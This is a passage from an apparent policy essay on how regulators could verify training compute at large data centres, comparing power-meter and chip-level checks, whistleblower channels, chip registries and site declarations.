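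For the second part, the verifier could compare the declared work with the amount of computing the chips should have done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that amount with sensors such as power meters. They also describe devices that would intercept data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips that would log their activity. Both could let a verifier check the work without seeing the operator's secrets, but they need more research. Until then, Baker and colleagues expect determined operators could get around them.

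People who work at the site are a more practical source of evidence for now. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, partly because neither requires new technology. Chaudhry also asked BIS for a confidential way for AI workers to report concerns. A technician at a converted mine could easily tell whether a hall contains ASICs or GPUs. Fewer people would know how many hours went into training, and a company could choose those people for their loyalty.

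A regulator could therefore start with equipment declarations, which it can check with existing methods, and treat the first reports on use as less reliable. It might still find large errors in the reported hours of use if a customer's report disagreed with the chip owner's.

### Whether chip tracking would be enough

Governments could track the chips instead of the sites. Scher and Thiergart give several reasons to prefer tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is easier to monitor. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and distributed training could spread one job over many of them. A chip registry would also be the best check on a mine that declared no accelerators.

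But Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data centers as well, and their argument is mostly about hidden sites. A former mine with a 100 MW connection is not hidden. Knowing that 26,000 GPUs are in Marble also doesn't show who is using them, whether they form one cluster or how many hours they spend on training. A chip registry could collect those details too, but it would then collect much the same information as a site declaration.

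Chip tracking also faces political obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that in early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a licensing system for chip exports, with tiers based on the buyer's planned computing capacity. The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage.

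A registry that started with new sales would also miss chips already installed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Site declarations would cover any of them at sites above the threshold, if the companies there reported honestly.
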